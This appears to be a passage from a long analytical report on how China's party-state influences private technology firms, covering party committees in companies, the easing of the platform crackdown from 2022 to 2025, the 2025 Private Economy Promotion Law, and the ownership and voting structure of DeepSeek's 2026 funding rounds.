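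Cheng and Li (2025) found that private firms with a higher proportion of party directors invested more efficiently, which they attributed to the party organisation's advice and supervision. Investment efficiency usually means how closely a firm's spending matches what its size, growth and opportunities would predict, so a firm can improve its score by cutting projects that look too large. A very expensive attempt to build AGI would look too large by that standard. The same supervision that helps an ordinary manufacturer could therefore hold back an AI lab, although Cheng and Li did not test this.

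Research on listed Chinese companies has found that those with party branch involvement tend to spend less on innovation but get better results from it. These companies may waste less, or they may avoid research that could fail.

Party units also seem to move firms' spending towards the party's goals. In a nationwide survey, firms with party committees invested significantly more in environmental protection (Guo et al., 2024, *Do private firms invest more in environmental protection under political control?*). Other survey research has found that firms with a party branch are more likely to sign labour contracts and offer stable jobs, especially where unemployment is high. Some scholars think units also help firms get bank loans and official approvals, but here the unit's effect is particularly hard to separate from that of the owner's connections.

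If party units do push firms towards official priorities, their effect on AI depends on those priorities. A party secretary has good reason to support a larger computing budget while the leadership wants faster progress in AI, but could argue for restraint if the policy changed.

### Ceremony or chain of command

Supporters say party units are good for business. An article in Sixth Tone, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, argued that party branches improve productivity and innovation and increase spending on training. It also conceded that founding families fear losing control of their firms, and that party organisations ultimately follow political ideology rather than the market. The Nation, however, described the units' earlier role as mainly recruiting members and putting on courses and social events.

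Critics see party committees as a means of control that the party can use when it needs to. CHOICE described the units as policing loyalty and, in some cases, as a way to steer executives' decisions. The legal scholar Xianchu Zhang argued in *Integration of CCP Leadership with Corporate Governance* that the campaign since 2018 to put the party at the core of companies had reversed four decades of reform aimed at separating politics from business.

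The party constitution makes the critics' case plausible. Suppose a city's party committee wanted a private firm to drop a foreign deal:

1. The city committee could instruct the firm's party unit. Under Article 16, a lower unit may ask for a decision to be changed, but if the higher body insists, the unit must carry it out and keep its disagreement private.
2. The firm's party secretary, who may also be a vice-president, could then press the chief executive to drop the deal.
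3. If the secretary refused to do so, the party could discipline the secretary, with expulsion as the heaviest penalty, or put someone else in charge of the unit.

The procedure stops there unless the firm's leaders are party members. The secretary of a private firm's party unit has no legal power to cancel a contract, and the party constitution does not let the unit overrule the board. The Company Law imposes a duty of loyalty to the company on directors and senior executives, but does not specify what a vice-president should do if that duty conflicts with a party order. If the chief executive still refused, the authorities would have to use a regulator.

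In practice, officials have usually gone to the regulator first. The published accounts of the Ant and Didi cases describe summonses, spoken warnings and formal orders from state agencies, but no instructions passed through a party committee. This is limited evidence that party committees are a secondary tool, because an instruction that a firm quietly obeyed would leave no public trace.

Party units are probably more than ceremonial in decisions about content and senior appointments, at least at firms like NetEase and CVTE. There is no known case of a private technology firm's party committee ordering or stopping a large investment. In investment decisions, the units probably matter mainly as a source of information for the party. A committee of senior managers knows about a major project long before regulators would learn of it from a public filing, and the party can ask the committee to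 report.

Investors find this uncertainty difficult to price. According to the Asian Corporate Governance Association, cited by MacroPolo, just 3% of foreign investors considered the party's role in listed companies clear and accountable. A founder worried about a golden share can sometimes negotiate who buys it, or keep sensitive work in another subsidiary. Neither tactic removes the obligation to form a party unit, which depends on who the firm employs. A lab could avoid that obligation only by hiring almost no party members, which would rule out some of the best graduates of China's universities.

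## The return to courting private firms from 2023

When the leadership began to court private technology firms again, it kept its golden shares and party units. But regulators gradually eased fines and investigations, and senior officials spoke much more warmly about private business. The first promises came in March 2022, while the CAC was still investigating Didi. The last main text, a law to promote the private economy, took effect in May 2025.

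### The first promises, in 2022

Vice-Premier Liu He's Financial Stability and Development Committee had called for stronger regulation three days before the Shanghai exchange halted Ant's listing. But on March 16, 2022, it told regulators to finish rectifying the large platform companies as soon as possible, through transparent and predictable regulation, according to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022). It also supported listings abroad and said that any agency planning a policy that would significantly affect the capital market had to coordinate it with the financial regulators first.

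Levine and Li (2022), in *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground*, described the meeting as an urgent response to a plunging stock market and falling growth expectations. Earlier that week Chinese shares and bonds had dropped by margins not seen since 2008, according to the Atlantic Council's *Beijing’s message to financial markets*. On the day of the statement Hong Kong's Hang Seng Index rose 9%.

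Investors may have read more into the statement than the committee had promised. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, took it to mean that the regulations would stay but officials would apply them better.

The Politburo, which ranks far above Liu's committee, made a similar promise on April 29 to complete the rectification of platforms, move to regular supervision and introduce specific measures to support the industry, according to the translation in CSIS's *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022). Alibaba's shares rose 15.7% that day and Tencent's 11.1%, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Tencent, Other Chinese Internet Giants Soar* reported. On May 17 Liu told technology executives that he supported platforms and their stock listings, according to CGTN's *Chinese Vice Premier Liu He pledges support for digital platforms* (2022). The official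 summary of that meeting, translated in DigiChina's *Liu He*, still made national cyber and data security the basis for encouraging innovation, and two months later the CAC fined Didi.

No company could have enforced any of these statements in court. They set no deadline and named no power that regulators would give up. The most concrete commitment, to coordinate policies that affect the market, was an instruction from one part of the government to the others.

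### What was complete in January 2023

In early January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the central bank's party secretary, said that the rectification of 14 platform companies' financial businesses was "basically completed", with a few issues left, according to Euronews (2023). Free Malaysia Today's headline, *Top official claims China's two-year tech crackdown is over* (2023), greatly overstated his claim. Guo was talking about payments, lending and other financial services, and did not say that regulators had finished with competition, data or online content.

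Another central bank official, Ma Jianyang, was more cautious on January 13. Jiang (2023), in *Platform companies basically rectified most problems of their financial businesses*, reported him saying that regulators would press the 14 companies to fix their remaining problems and would not tolerate illegal financial activity. Ma also said China now had the basic framework for supervising these businesses routinely. The fine that closed Ant's case was still six months away, and an investor linked to the CAC had just taken a 1% stake in an Alibaba unit. So Guo's statement meant that the financial regulators had nearly finished one campaign, while other agencies carried on.

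### Li Qiang's meeting and the 31-point guidelines

On July 12, 2023, the new premier, Li Qiang, met the main platform companies. Meituan, Douyin and the social network Xiaohongshu gave their views, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium on platform economy* (2023). Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Alibaba also attended and that the discount shopping company PDD sent written remarks. Li praised the platforms for creating jobs and demand. He asked governments at all levels to make regulation more predictable, lower compliance costs, improve the security assessment of new technologies and talk to the companies regularly.

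The same morning, the NDRC published examples of platform investments it approved of. The ten most valuable platform companies had raised their investment in fields such as chips, autonomous driving, new energy and agriculture by 15.6% in the first quarter from the previous quarter, according to TMTPost (2023).

A week later the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued 31 guidelines on the private economy. WilmerHale's *China Issues New Policy to Boost Private Economy* (2023) went through them in detail. The most relevant to technology firms were these:

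- Officials should not use licences, inspections or similar procedures to keep private firms out of a market.
- They should not treat ordinary commercial disputes as crimes, or freeze more of a firm's assets than a case requires.
- Regulators should publish their standards and not punish minor violations.
- Qualified private firms should be able to raise money by listing shares and selling bonds.
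- The party would continue to strengthen its leadership of the private economy.

On August 1 the NDRC assigned the work to specific ministries. For example, three agencies were to encourage private firms to take a leading role in research on AI, cloud computing and industrial software.

Guidelines of this kind bind officials through party discipline and give firms no right to sue. The 2023 text included one way to shame governments that cheated private businesses. According to *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (Horsley, 2025), officials were to record those governments' broken contracts, unpaid bills and refusals to obey court judgments on a national credit database, although not on the version open to the public. WilmerHale doubted that the reforms would last, because the party has long preferred state-owned firms. It also noted that the guidelines called for stronger enforcement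 of competition law, which the authorities had already used against large private companies.

### Bao Fan's detention and the gaming draft

Two events in 2023 made the promises harder to believe. In February, about five weeks after Guo's statement, the investment bank China Renaissance announced that it could not reach its founder, Bao Fan. He had arranged some of the largest deals in the Chinese internet industry, including the merger that created today's Didi. The bank's shares fell 28% the next day. It then said that Bao was cooperating with an investigation by the Chinese authorities, who gave no public explanation at the time. He resigned a year later and was released in August 2025, according to press reports.

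Bao's detention probably belonged to a separate anti-corruption campaign in finance, because the authorities were already investigating the bank's former president. It is therefore weak evidence that the platform crackdown had resumed. But founders and investors still had reason to worry, because a promise of predictable regulation is less reassuring if the person who arranges their funding can disappear without a stated reason.

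The second event was a draft rule on games, which the press and publication regulator released on December 22, 2023. It would have banned rewards for logging in daily, making a first purchase or making repeated purchases, and required games to limit how much money players could add to their accounts. These rewards keep people playing and paying, so the draft threatened the industry's main source of income. Tencent's shares fell about 12% that day and NetEase's about 25%, which cut their combined market value by nearly $80 billion.

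The regulator began to retreat the next day, when it promised to study the industry's concerns. On December 25 it approved 105 new games. Reuters reported in early January that the authorities had removed Feng Shixin, the propaganda official in charge of the publishing bureau that oversees games. Later that month the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

The "mental opium" sell-off of August 2021 did not stop the same regulator from cutting children's playing time later that month. In 2023, however, it gave up a rule after the market fell. This is the clearest case in these years of a market fall changing a policy.

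The leadership may still not have changed its mind. In March 2022, Liu's committee had told agencies to clear market-moving policies with the financial regulators. If the games regulator had failed to do so, the leadership could have punished Feng for breaking that instruction, whatever it thought of the draft.

### The symposium of February 17, 2025

Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on February 17, 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) has the fullest official account in English. Xi promised to remove barriers to fair competition, ease access to finance and deal with unpaid bills. He said officials would act against arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures. He also warned that no illegal activity would escape punishment and asked firms to follow the "modern corporate system with Chinese characteristics", the phrase that had worried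 foreign observers in 2020.

Sources disagree about how many such meetings preceded this one. SinoInsider, an outlet strongly hostile to the party, counted it as the third since 2018 in *Analyzing Xi’s private enterprise symposium*. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* also listed two earlier meetings, in 2018 and 2020, but finews.asia's *Is China’s Tech Crackdown Finally Over?* listed only the 2018 meeting.

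The official records support finews.asia and show that the 2025 symposium was the second on private enterprises. The first was on November 1, 2018, according to the Xinhua report *Xi stresses unswerving support for development of private enterprises* (Newsgd, 2018). The meeting on July 21, 2020 was for entrepreneurs of every kind, and Xi began his speech by greeting the heads of state-owned and foreign-funded companies as well as private ones (*Speech at a Meeting with Entrepreneurs*, Xi, 2025). The party newspaper Guiyang Daily (2025) also paired the 2025 symposium with the 2018 one, saying Xi attended "again".

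Xi made similar promises before the crackdown, which is a reason to be cautious about those of 2025. At a meeting in 2018, he promised cheaper finance, fair competition and protection for entrepreneurs and their property, and told entrepreneurs to feel "totally reassured". At another in July 2020, he promised all firms equal protection of property rights. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing less than four months later.

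Xi's 2025 meeting with entrepreneurs differed from his 2018 one more in who attended than in what was promised. In 2018 he invited more than 50 entrepreneurs, including Robin Li of the search company Baidu and Pony Ma of Tencent, according to Guiyang Daily and CCAS's *Xi Jinping Reassures Private Enterprises*. In 2025 there were 31. The Japanese research institute RIETI counted five of the six speakers as "hard tech". They came from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, Will Semiconductor, Unitree Robotics and Xiaomi. The sixth ran New Hope, an agricultural company. No property developers attended, and five of the guests were born after 1980.

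The seating attracted almost as much attention as the speeches. According to SinoInsider, fourteen entrepreneurs sat opposite Xi. Only two of them, Jack Ma and Pony Ma, had made their names with consumer internet platforms, and neither spoke. The row also included Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, but not Robin Li. Less than a month earlier, DeepSeek's R1 model had set off a fall in American technology shares.

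Jack Ma's presence at the meeting mattered most to investors, because he had largely stayed out of public view since 2020. Bishop thought Ma's seat and handshake with Xi showed that the leadership had rehabilitated him. Da Silva, in *What does Jack Ma's return to the spotlight mean?*, also reported doubts about this, since Ma did not speak and Chinese media gave him little coverage. Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba’s Jack Ma*, cited analysts who called the meeting a "symbolic" end to a crackdown that had in practice ended years earlier. The day after the meeting, Alibaba's shares were up more than 55% since the start of the year, but much of that gain had come before the meeting, as investors reacted to DeepSeek.

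### What the Private Economy Promotion Law can enforce

The national legislature adopted the Private Economy Promotion Law on April 30, 2025, and it took effect on May 20. It has 78 articles, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law dedicated to promoting private sector* (2025), and is China's first basic law on the private sector. Firms can cite the law in court, unlike the earlier speeches and guidelines.

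Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law at Yale, found little new in the private sector law. Article 12 makes private businesses equally eligible for state support. Article 45 bars officials from applying new rules retroactively. Article 61 forbids them to collect unlawful fees or impose unlawful fines. Firms could already sue agencies over both under the Administrative Litigation Law. Articles 71 to 73 make the responsible officials personally liable to sanctions. The Diplomat (2025) noted that other articles require local governments and state firms to pay their bills promptly. Chen, in *China’s new private sector law takes aim at ‘profit-driven’ enforcement*, highlighted the ban on agencies punishing firms to raise revenue.

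These provisions deal mainly with abuses by local officials. The central authorities carried out most of the platform crackdown, often under laws that allowed it. If the law had been in force then, it would probably have made little difference:

| Action | What the 2025 law would have offered the firm |
|---|---|
| Halt of Ant's listing | Very little. The exchange relied on listing rules already in force, and the draft lending rules gave existing lenders time to adjust. |
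| Ban on for-profit tutoring | No compensation, unless officials had made a specific commitment to the firm. |
| Alibaba's competition fine | No new defence, because SAMR applied an existing law. |
| Didi's data fine | Perhaps an argument about retroactivity. But the CAC said that Didi's violations were still going on when the new privacy law took effect. |
| An unlawful fine by a city government | A clearer basis for a lawsuit, and possible sanctions for the officials responsible. |

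Horsley regarded the missing compensation as a serious gap. In more than 150 investment agreements, China has promised to compensate foreign investors for indirect expropriation, meaning policy changes that destroy the value of a business, but this law makes no such promise to Chinese investors. Horsley's earlier analysis of the draft, Brookings' *Will China’s private economy promotion law reassure its private sector?* (2025), cites a 2023 survey in which private firms' greatest concern about the business environment was inconsistent policy.

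Legislators also dropped a clause that would have required governments to report regularly on their treatment of private firms. That leaves complaints and lawsuits as the main remedies, and companies seldom sue a regulator they will have to deal with again. The Caixin commentary *China's New Law for Private Business Needs Judicial Teeth* (2025) added that the law's standards are less clear than those of older laws, and that officials have little experience enforcing them. Some local governments are also too short of money to comply. The Diplomat reported that many local governments were still changing contracts unilaterally or refusing to pay.

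Xu (2025), in *A Great Leap Forward*, was much more positive, arguing that the law was a structural reform that gave private business a firmer place in the constitutional order. Xu could prove right about disputes with local governments if courts start ruling for companies. Local rules may also help. Shanghai Municipality (2026) has issued its own regulations under the law, and their aims include fair participation in market competition.

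The law may also not cover every part of the large internet groups, because it applies to businesses that Chinese citizens control and not to foreign-controlled ones. In a VIE group, the licence-holding company should qualify, but whether the offshore parent's Chinese subsidiary qualifies probably depends on who controls the parent. A company whose founder holds most of the votes could show Chinese control more easily than one with many foreign shareholders.

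### The economy during the reversal

Each of the main announcements came when the economy was doing badly. The mid-2023 figures in the table come from WilmerHale and Beijing Review, the 2022 growth target from Lincoln Daily News' *China signals easing of tech squeeze in bid to lift economy*, and the fall in foreign investment from Brookings.

| Date | Announcement | Economic conditions |
|---|---|---|
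| March 2022 | Liu's committee asks regulators to finish rectification soon | The steepest market falls since 2008 |
| April 2022 | The Politburo promises to complete it | Shanghai in lockdown, and a 5.5% growth target for the year slipping out of reach |
| January 2023 | Guo says financial rectification is nearly complete | Growth of only about 3% in 2022 |
| July 2023 | Li meets the platforms; the 31 guidelines appear | Quarterly growth down from 2.2% to 0.8%; youth unemployment at a record 21.3%; private investment down 0.2% in the first half, while state investment rose 8.1% |
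| February 2025 | Xi's symposium | A new 10% US tariff, weak consumption and a 27.1% fall in foreign direct investment in 2024 |

In August 2023 the statistics bureau stopped publishing the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24. It resumed in January 2024 with a new measure that left out students.

It is hard to tell how much of this damage the crackdown itself caused. The clearest loss is in share prices. Free Malaysia Today reported that sell-offs had wiped out up to 70% of Chinese technology companies' market value. The losses totaled more than $1 trillion, or about 6% of China's output in 2022. But share prices don't measure output, and many of the shareholders were foreign.

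Strict Covid controls, which lasted until December 2022, and defaults by property developers also hurt jobs and investment. Many developers are private, so the property slump pulls down the figures for private investment. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) reports that private investment outside property grew 6% in 2024. Total private investment, including property, was roughly flat. The slump probably also explains part of the gap between private and state investment in 2023. The crackdown very likely added to youth unemployment, since tutoring and internet companies had hired many graduates, but these figures do not show by how much.

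The exact share may not have mattered to the leadership's decisions. Officials had no quick way to revive the property market, but they could stop scaring technology companies at almost no cost to the budget.

### Why the leadership changed course

The timing fits the view that the party-state yielded to economic pressure. Liu's committee met within days of a market collapse, and the 31 guidelines appeared two days after the poor growth figures for the second quarter of 2023. The Conference Board's *Can China Engineer a Turnaround of Its Weakening Private Economy?* (2023) described leaders as increasingly worried by the slow recovery. Both symposiums on private enterprises took place during trade disputes with the United States, and Larry Hu, an economist at Macquarie whom Gordon cited, thought the looming trade war had made Beijing friendlier to business in 2025. Li's choice of platforms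 to invite in 2023 also fits this view, because Meituan and Douyin are useful to a government that needs jobs and consumer spending.

The start of the crackdown fits the same pattern. China's economy shrank 1.6% in the first half of 2020, when Xi was promising to protect businesses, and the authorities moved against Ant only after growth had returned. But officials kept adding penalties and rules for a year after Chinese technology shares began falling in February 2021. They apparently tolerated losses to the shareholders of a few companies until the whole market was falling and the growth target was in danger.

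Some observers believe the authorities had finished what they set out to do. Pan Helin of Zhejiang University said in China Daily's *Support welcomed for platform economy* that the two-year rectification had removed illegal and unfair practices and was nearly complete. Morgan Stanley's economists also said the cycle of regulatory tightening had ended, according to finews.asia. This view would explain why regulators fined Didi and Ant after the first promises of 2022, since they were closing their cases, and why the new rules on data, listings and online lending stayed in force. Alibaba and Meituan, which had paid competition fines in 2021, were welcome at the later meetings.

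The weakness of this account is that nobody published a plan or an end date in advance, and any campaign that stops can look finished afterwards. In March 2022 the committee also wanted to complete the work "as soon as possible", which sounds more like officials cutting a programme short than reaching its planned end.

The 2025 guest list is the best evidence that the leadership had come to favour strategic technology over consumer platforms. Chip, battery and robot makers sat at the front, and Zhang Jun, an economist at China Galaxy Securities, told Yicai that technology entrepreneurs made up a larger share of the guests than in 2018. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told da Silva that Beijing was moving from crackdowns to "controlled engagement", in which private firms must align with national priorities. The NDRC's praise in 2023 for platforms that invested in chips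 also suggests a shift towards strategic technology.

But this preference is older than the crackdown. The 2018 speakers came from fields such as software, medicine, environmental protection and cybersecurity, and in July 2020 Xi was already calling for breakthroughs in core technologies. Reddy likewise considered the selection of the 2025 speakers consistent with existing priorities. Jack Ma's seat is also ambiguous, because he was the person most likely to reassure investors in consumer companies, but Alibaba had also become one of China's leading developers of AI models.

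Economic pain is the most convincing explanation for the timing of the reversal, and the older preference for strategic technology explains who gained most from it by 2025. The idea that the campaign was finished explains why so many of the crackdown's rules survived. Together, these explanations support a limited form of the claim that officials bend under pressure. Officials used their powers less and withdrew a rule on games, but they kept all the main forms of leverage.

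The risk to AI investors depends on which motive lasts. If officials were lenient only because growth was weak, a recovery could end the leniency, as it seems to have done in 2020. Support that depends on rivalry with the United States should last longer, and it favours the companies that build advanced models. It is harder to predict how officials will treat a lab whose main product is a consumer chatbot, because it develops technology that Xi wants but also handles the personal data and public speech that the CAC polices.

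## DeepSeek's move from self-funding to state investors

DeepSeek, an AI lab in Hangzhou, had no outside investors for almost three years. Between June and October 2026, it raised about 156.5 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds, about a fifth of it from state-backed institutions. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still appears to control nearly all the votes. A state fund is the only investor reported to have votes of its own, though it invested only a tenth as much as Tencent in the first round.

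### Three years on a hedge fund's money

Liang also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with computer models. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet until 2026, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). The lab's operating company dates from July 2023. It began with 1 million yuan of registered capital, the sum shareholders formally commit, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026).

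Liang explained his distance from venture capital in two interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. In 2023 he said that venture capitalists wanted quick products and a way to cash out, which did not suit a lab that put research first. In 2024 he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that the American ban on advanced chips was. He mentioned no fear of the party-state in either explanation, but a Chinese founder would be unlikely to mention one in a published interview.

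A hedge fund could afford the lab partly because DeepSeek trained its models cheaply. In a technical report, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors several times at an online meeting in May 2026 that DeepSeek's aim was AGI. He said the company wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Anyone who invested after that meeting had reason to expect that profit would not come first.

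Officials took an interest in DeepSeek more than a year before it had a state shareholder. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a discussion of the government's annual work report on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. In February Liang sat opposite Xi at the symposium for private entrepreneurs, and China's three state-owned telecommunications operators added DeepSeek's models to their cloud services. The authorities also reportedly began requiring some DeepSeek staff to get approval before traveling abroad.

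### The June 2026 round

DeepSeek began looking for outside money in April 2026 and closed its first round in June, raising about 51 billion yuan (more than $7 billion). Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan, though some observers had expected the state's main chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, to lead it.

金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) listed the other contributions. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and a related fund about 5 billion. NetEase, the online retailer JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital invested about 3 billion each, and two smaller firms about 1.5 billion each. The National AI Industry Investment Fund invested about 980 million yuan, which most reports round to 1 billion.

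Except for the state fund, the outside investors do not own DeepSeek shares directly. The arrangement works like this:

1. The investors put their money, about 30 billion yuan in all, into a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli. They are limited partners, so they share in its profits but do not manage it.
2. The partnership owns 8.52% of DeepSeek's operating company.
3. A company called Hangzhou Chengce manages the partnership and decides how it votes.
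4. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce.

A founder's share of the vote normally shrinks when the company sells new shares. Liang kept nearly all of his control because he casts the votes attached to the shares that Tencent and the other investors bought.

The investors also agreed not to sell for five years and did not expect board seats, according to The Information, which cited two people familiar with the deal. 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026) summarised that report, including the exceptions for the national AI fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly, has voting rights and can sell at any time.

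Company registration data support part of this account. They list the fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Direct shareholders normally have votes, so the reported voting right is plausible. But the registry does not show voting rights or sale restrictions, and The Information's two sources are still the main evidence for both.

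The government set up the fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and the third phase of the state chip fund is one of its backers. It invested less than 2% of that capital in DeepSeek's first round, so a shortage of money does not explain why it bought so little.

### What a 0.28% stake is worth

Estimates of DeepSeek's value after the June round range from 320 billion to about 400 billion yuan. The Information reported more than $50 billion, or about 339 billion yuan. Jiang's source gave about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) estimated 320 to 350 billion yuan from the filings of listed companies with small indirect holdings.

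The fund's 980 million yuan would buy 0.29% of the company at a valuation of 339 billion yuan, or 0.25% at 400 billion. Its registered stake is 0.28%, which is closer to the result at the lower valuation. The partnership's 30 billion yuan for 8.52% implies a valuation of about 352 billion yuan ($52 billion), which is also closer to the lower figure.

The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is a little over a quarter the size of a typical 1% golden share, but it cost far more. In June, 1% of DeepSeek would have cost about 3.5 billion yuan, while the four golden shares with known prices cost 14.3 million yuan together. The fund bought shares in the company that develops the models, at about the same price as Tencent, and it stands to gain if DeepSeek becomes more valuable.

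The fund's influence depends on DeepSeek's articles of association as well as the size of its stake. Under China's Company Law, shareholders of a limited liability company vote in proportion to their capital unless the articles provide otherwise. By default, the fund would have 0.28% of the votes, too few to change a result. The articles could give the fund a special approval right, like the one in the ByteDance subsidiary's charter, but nobody has reported that they do.

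Even an ordinary direct stake brings some access to information, because the same law lets any shareholder of a limited liability company read the minutes of shareholders' meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports, and ask to inspect the accounts. This access may be worth more than the votes to a state that wants to know what an AGI lab is spending and planning. Tencent holds its stake only through the partnership, so it has no such statutory right against DeepSeek itself.

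### The October 2026 round

DeepSeek started a second round in mid-July, a month after closing the first. It initially sought 50 billion yuan, then increased the target to 80 billion and later to about 100 billion, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). It took in about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). The new investors valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) including their money, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Without their money, the valuation was 510 billion yuan, about 45% more than the June share purchases implied.

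Tencent and CATL's funds again invested the most, with 10 billion yuan each. But state-backed investors supplied about 27% of the October round, up from 2% in June, according to figures from The Information summarised by the technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026).

Thirty-one investors entered through another partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each one's percentage contribution. Tencent's 10 billion yuan was 9.5653% of the total, so the partnership must have received about 104.5 billion yuan. Applying the other percentages to that total gives the amounts below, except for the national AI fund's 1 billion yuan, which Zhidongxi reported.

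| State-backed investor | Approximate amount in the October round |
|---|---|
| China Mobile | 8 billion yuan |
| CITIC Securities, a brokerage | 8 billion yuan |
| A fund linked to the insurer China Life | 5 billion yuan |
| China Telecom | 3 billion yuan |
| Two investors linked to the investment bank CICC | 2 billion yuan |
| A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.7 billion yuan |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 billion yuan |
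| Total | 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round |

The total matches the published 27%, which suggests that these are the investors The Information counted. The true share of state money is probably higher, because some of it came indirectly through other funds. Several state-owned banks acquired small indirect holdings in the June round through a national green development fund. In October, the Monolith fund that invested 7.5 billion yuan had 13 listed companies among its backers. One was Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder belongs to a county government.

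The state-backed companies in the partnership have no votes because DeepSeek again separated investment from voting rights, as it had in June, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Hangzhou Chengce manages the new partnership too, so Liang decides how it votes. China Mobile, which the central government controls, therefore has no more say in DeepSeek than another investor, the maker of Vivo phones.

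The national AI fund seems to have kept its separate position. It does not appear among the 31 partners, and the round was about 1 billion yuan larger than the partnership's total. DeepSeek's registered capital also rose by slightly more than the partnership's new stake accounts for, on the figures in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*. The difference is about 0.16% of the company, which is what 1 billion yuan would have bought. If those shares went to the fund, DeepSeek's ownership changed as follows:

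| Shareholder | After the June round | After the October round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and the other shareholders from before June | 91.2% | 75.3% |
| First investors' partnership, managed by Liang's company | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Second investors' partnership, managed by Liang's company | none | 17.3% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.28% | about 0.39% |

Liang's company directs the 24.3% held by the two partnerships. If he also controls the older shareholdings, which is likely but not fully documented, he casts more than 99% of the votes. Even if every state-backed investor in the October table had its own votes, together they would have only about 5%.

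### What DeepSeek wants the money for

DeepSeek plans to spend most of the new capital on computing power, model development and staff. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), it is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. An industry analyst cited there believed DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027, which would raise training costs several times over.

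The Information reported, and Caijing (2026) repeated, that DeepSeek doubled its target halfway through the round because advanced Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and it wanted reserves in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. Holding reserves is sensible for a lab that cannot count on raising money every year. DeepSeek could easily raise the extra money because investors wanted more shares than were on offer, even after the increases.

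DeepSeek had also lost some of its researchers to ByteDance, Xiaomi and other rivals, according to Zhitong Finance (2026). In September the lab, which then had about 300 employees, advertised 150 new positions. A valuation set by outside investors probably helps with recruitment, because staff can see what shares or options in the company might be worth.

Sales could not have paid for all this. In September Liang told investors that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, more than double the rate of a few months earlier. At that rate, DeepSeek would take 23 years to bring in what it raised in 2026, even if it had no expenses. High-Flyer might have been able to support a frugal lab indefinitely, but Liang's move to outside money suggests that he no longer thought a frugal lab could reach AGI.

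### State finance for a project the state does not run

On one reading, the party-state is paying for an AGI project and leaving the founder to run it. The terms of the two rounds are good evidence for this. Most state-backed investors accepted a structure that gives them no votes. A person familiar with the deal told 杨 that some investors had asked for better terms through their fund managers and were almost always told there was no room to negotiate. Investors also received few documents about the company. DeepSeek vetted the people and firms behind the investment funds, and rejected at least one backer that several funds had been competing to bring in.

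One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. If the leadership had ordered DeepSeek to accept state shareholders on the state's terms, that investor would presumably have been able to join.

DeepSeek did not depend on the state for money, either. Without the 28.7 billion yuan of state money in the table above, the October round would still have raised about 77 billion, 50% more than the original target. Some private investors may have joined because the participation of state institutions suggests official approval. But DeepSeek had already raised 98% of its first round from sources other than the state.

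Many of the state-backed companies also had commercial reasons to invest. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) points out that the telecommunications operators can connect DeepSeek to cloud services and business customers, and that chip companies are part of its supply chain. CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's planned stock listing, and a brokerage that hopes to earn fees from a listing has a reason to buy shares beforehand, whatever the government wants.

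### State money as a way in

On the opposite reading, the party-state is buying access now that it can turn into control later. The best evidence is the terms the national AI fund got in June. Tencent invested ten times as much but got no votes or direct shares, and it cannot sell for five years. The fund paid the same price per share and faced none of these restrictions. Its 980 million yuan was the smallest investment by any named investor, so DeepSeek must have agreed to those terms because of who the investor was, not how much it invested.

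Part of this may have a less political explanation. State funds often have internal rules about how they may hold assets, as the investor that stayed out in October did, and such rules may have prevented the national fund from joining a partnership run by a private founder. That would explain why the fund holds shares directly, and those shares would automatically carry votes. It would not explain why DeepSeek made an exception for this fund but refused one to another state investor, and it does not obviously explain the fund's freedom to sell.

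The fund's right to sell its shares at any time could matter more than its votes. If it sold during a dispute with Liang, the sum would be small, but other investors, who could not sell their own shares, would take the sale as a sign that DeepSeek had lost official support. That possibility can affect how Liang deals with officials even if the fund never sells or threatens to.

State money grew from 2% of one round to 27% of the next, which also fits this reading. DeepSeek could have managed without that money in 2026, but it might find the money harder to replace in the collapse it is saving for, when private investors would lose interest. State institutions would then be the most likely source of another 100 billion yuan and could ask for voting rights in return.
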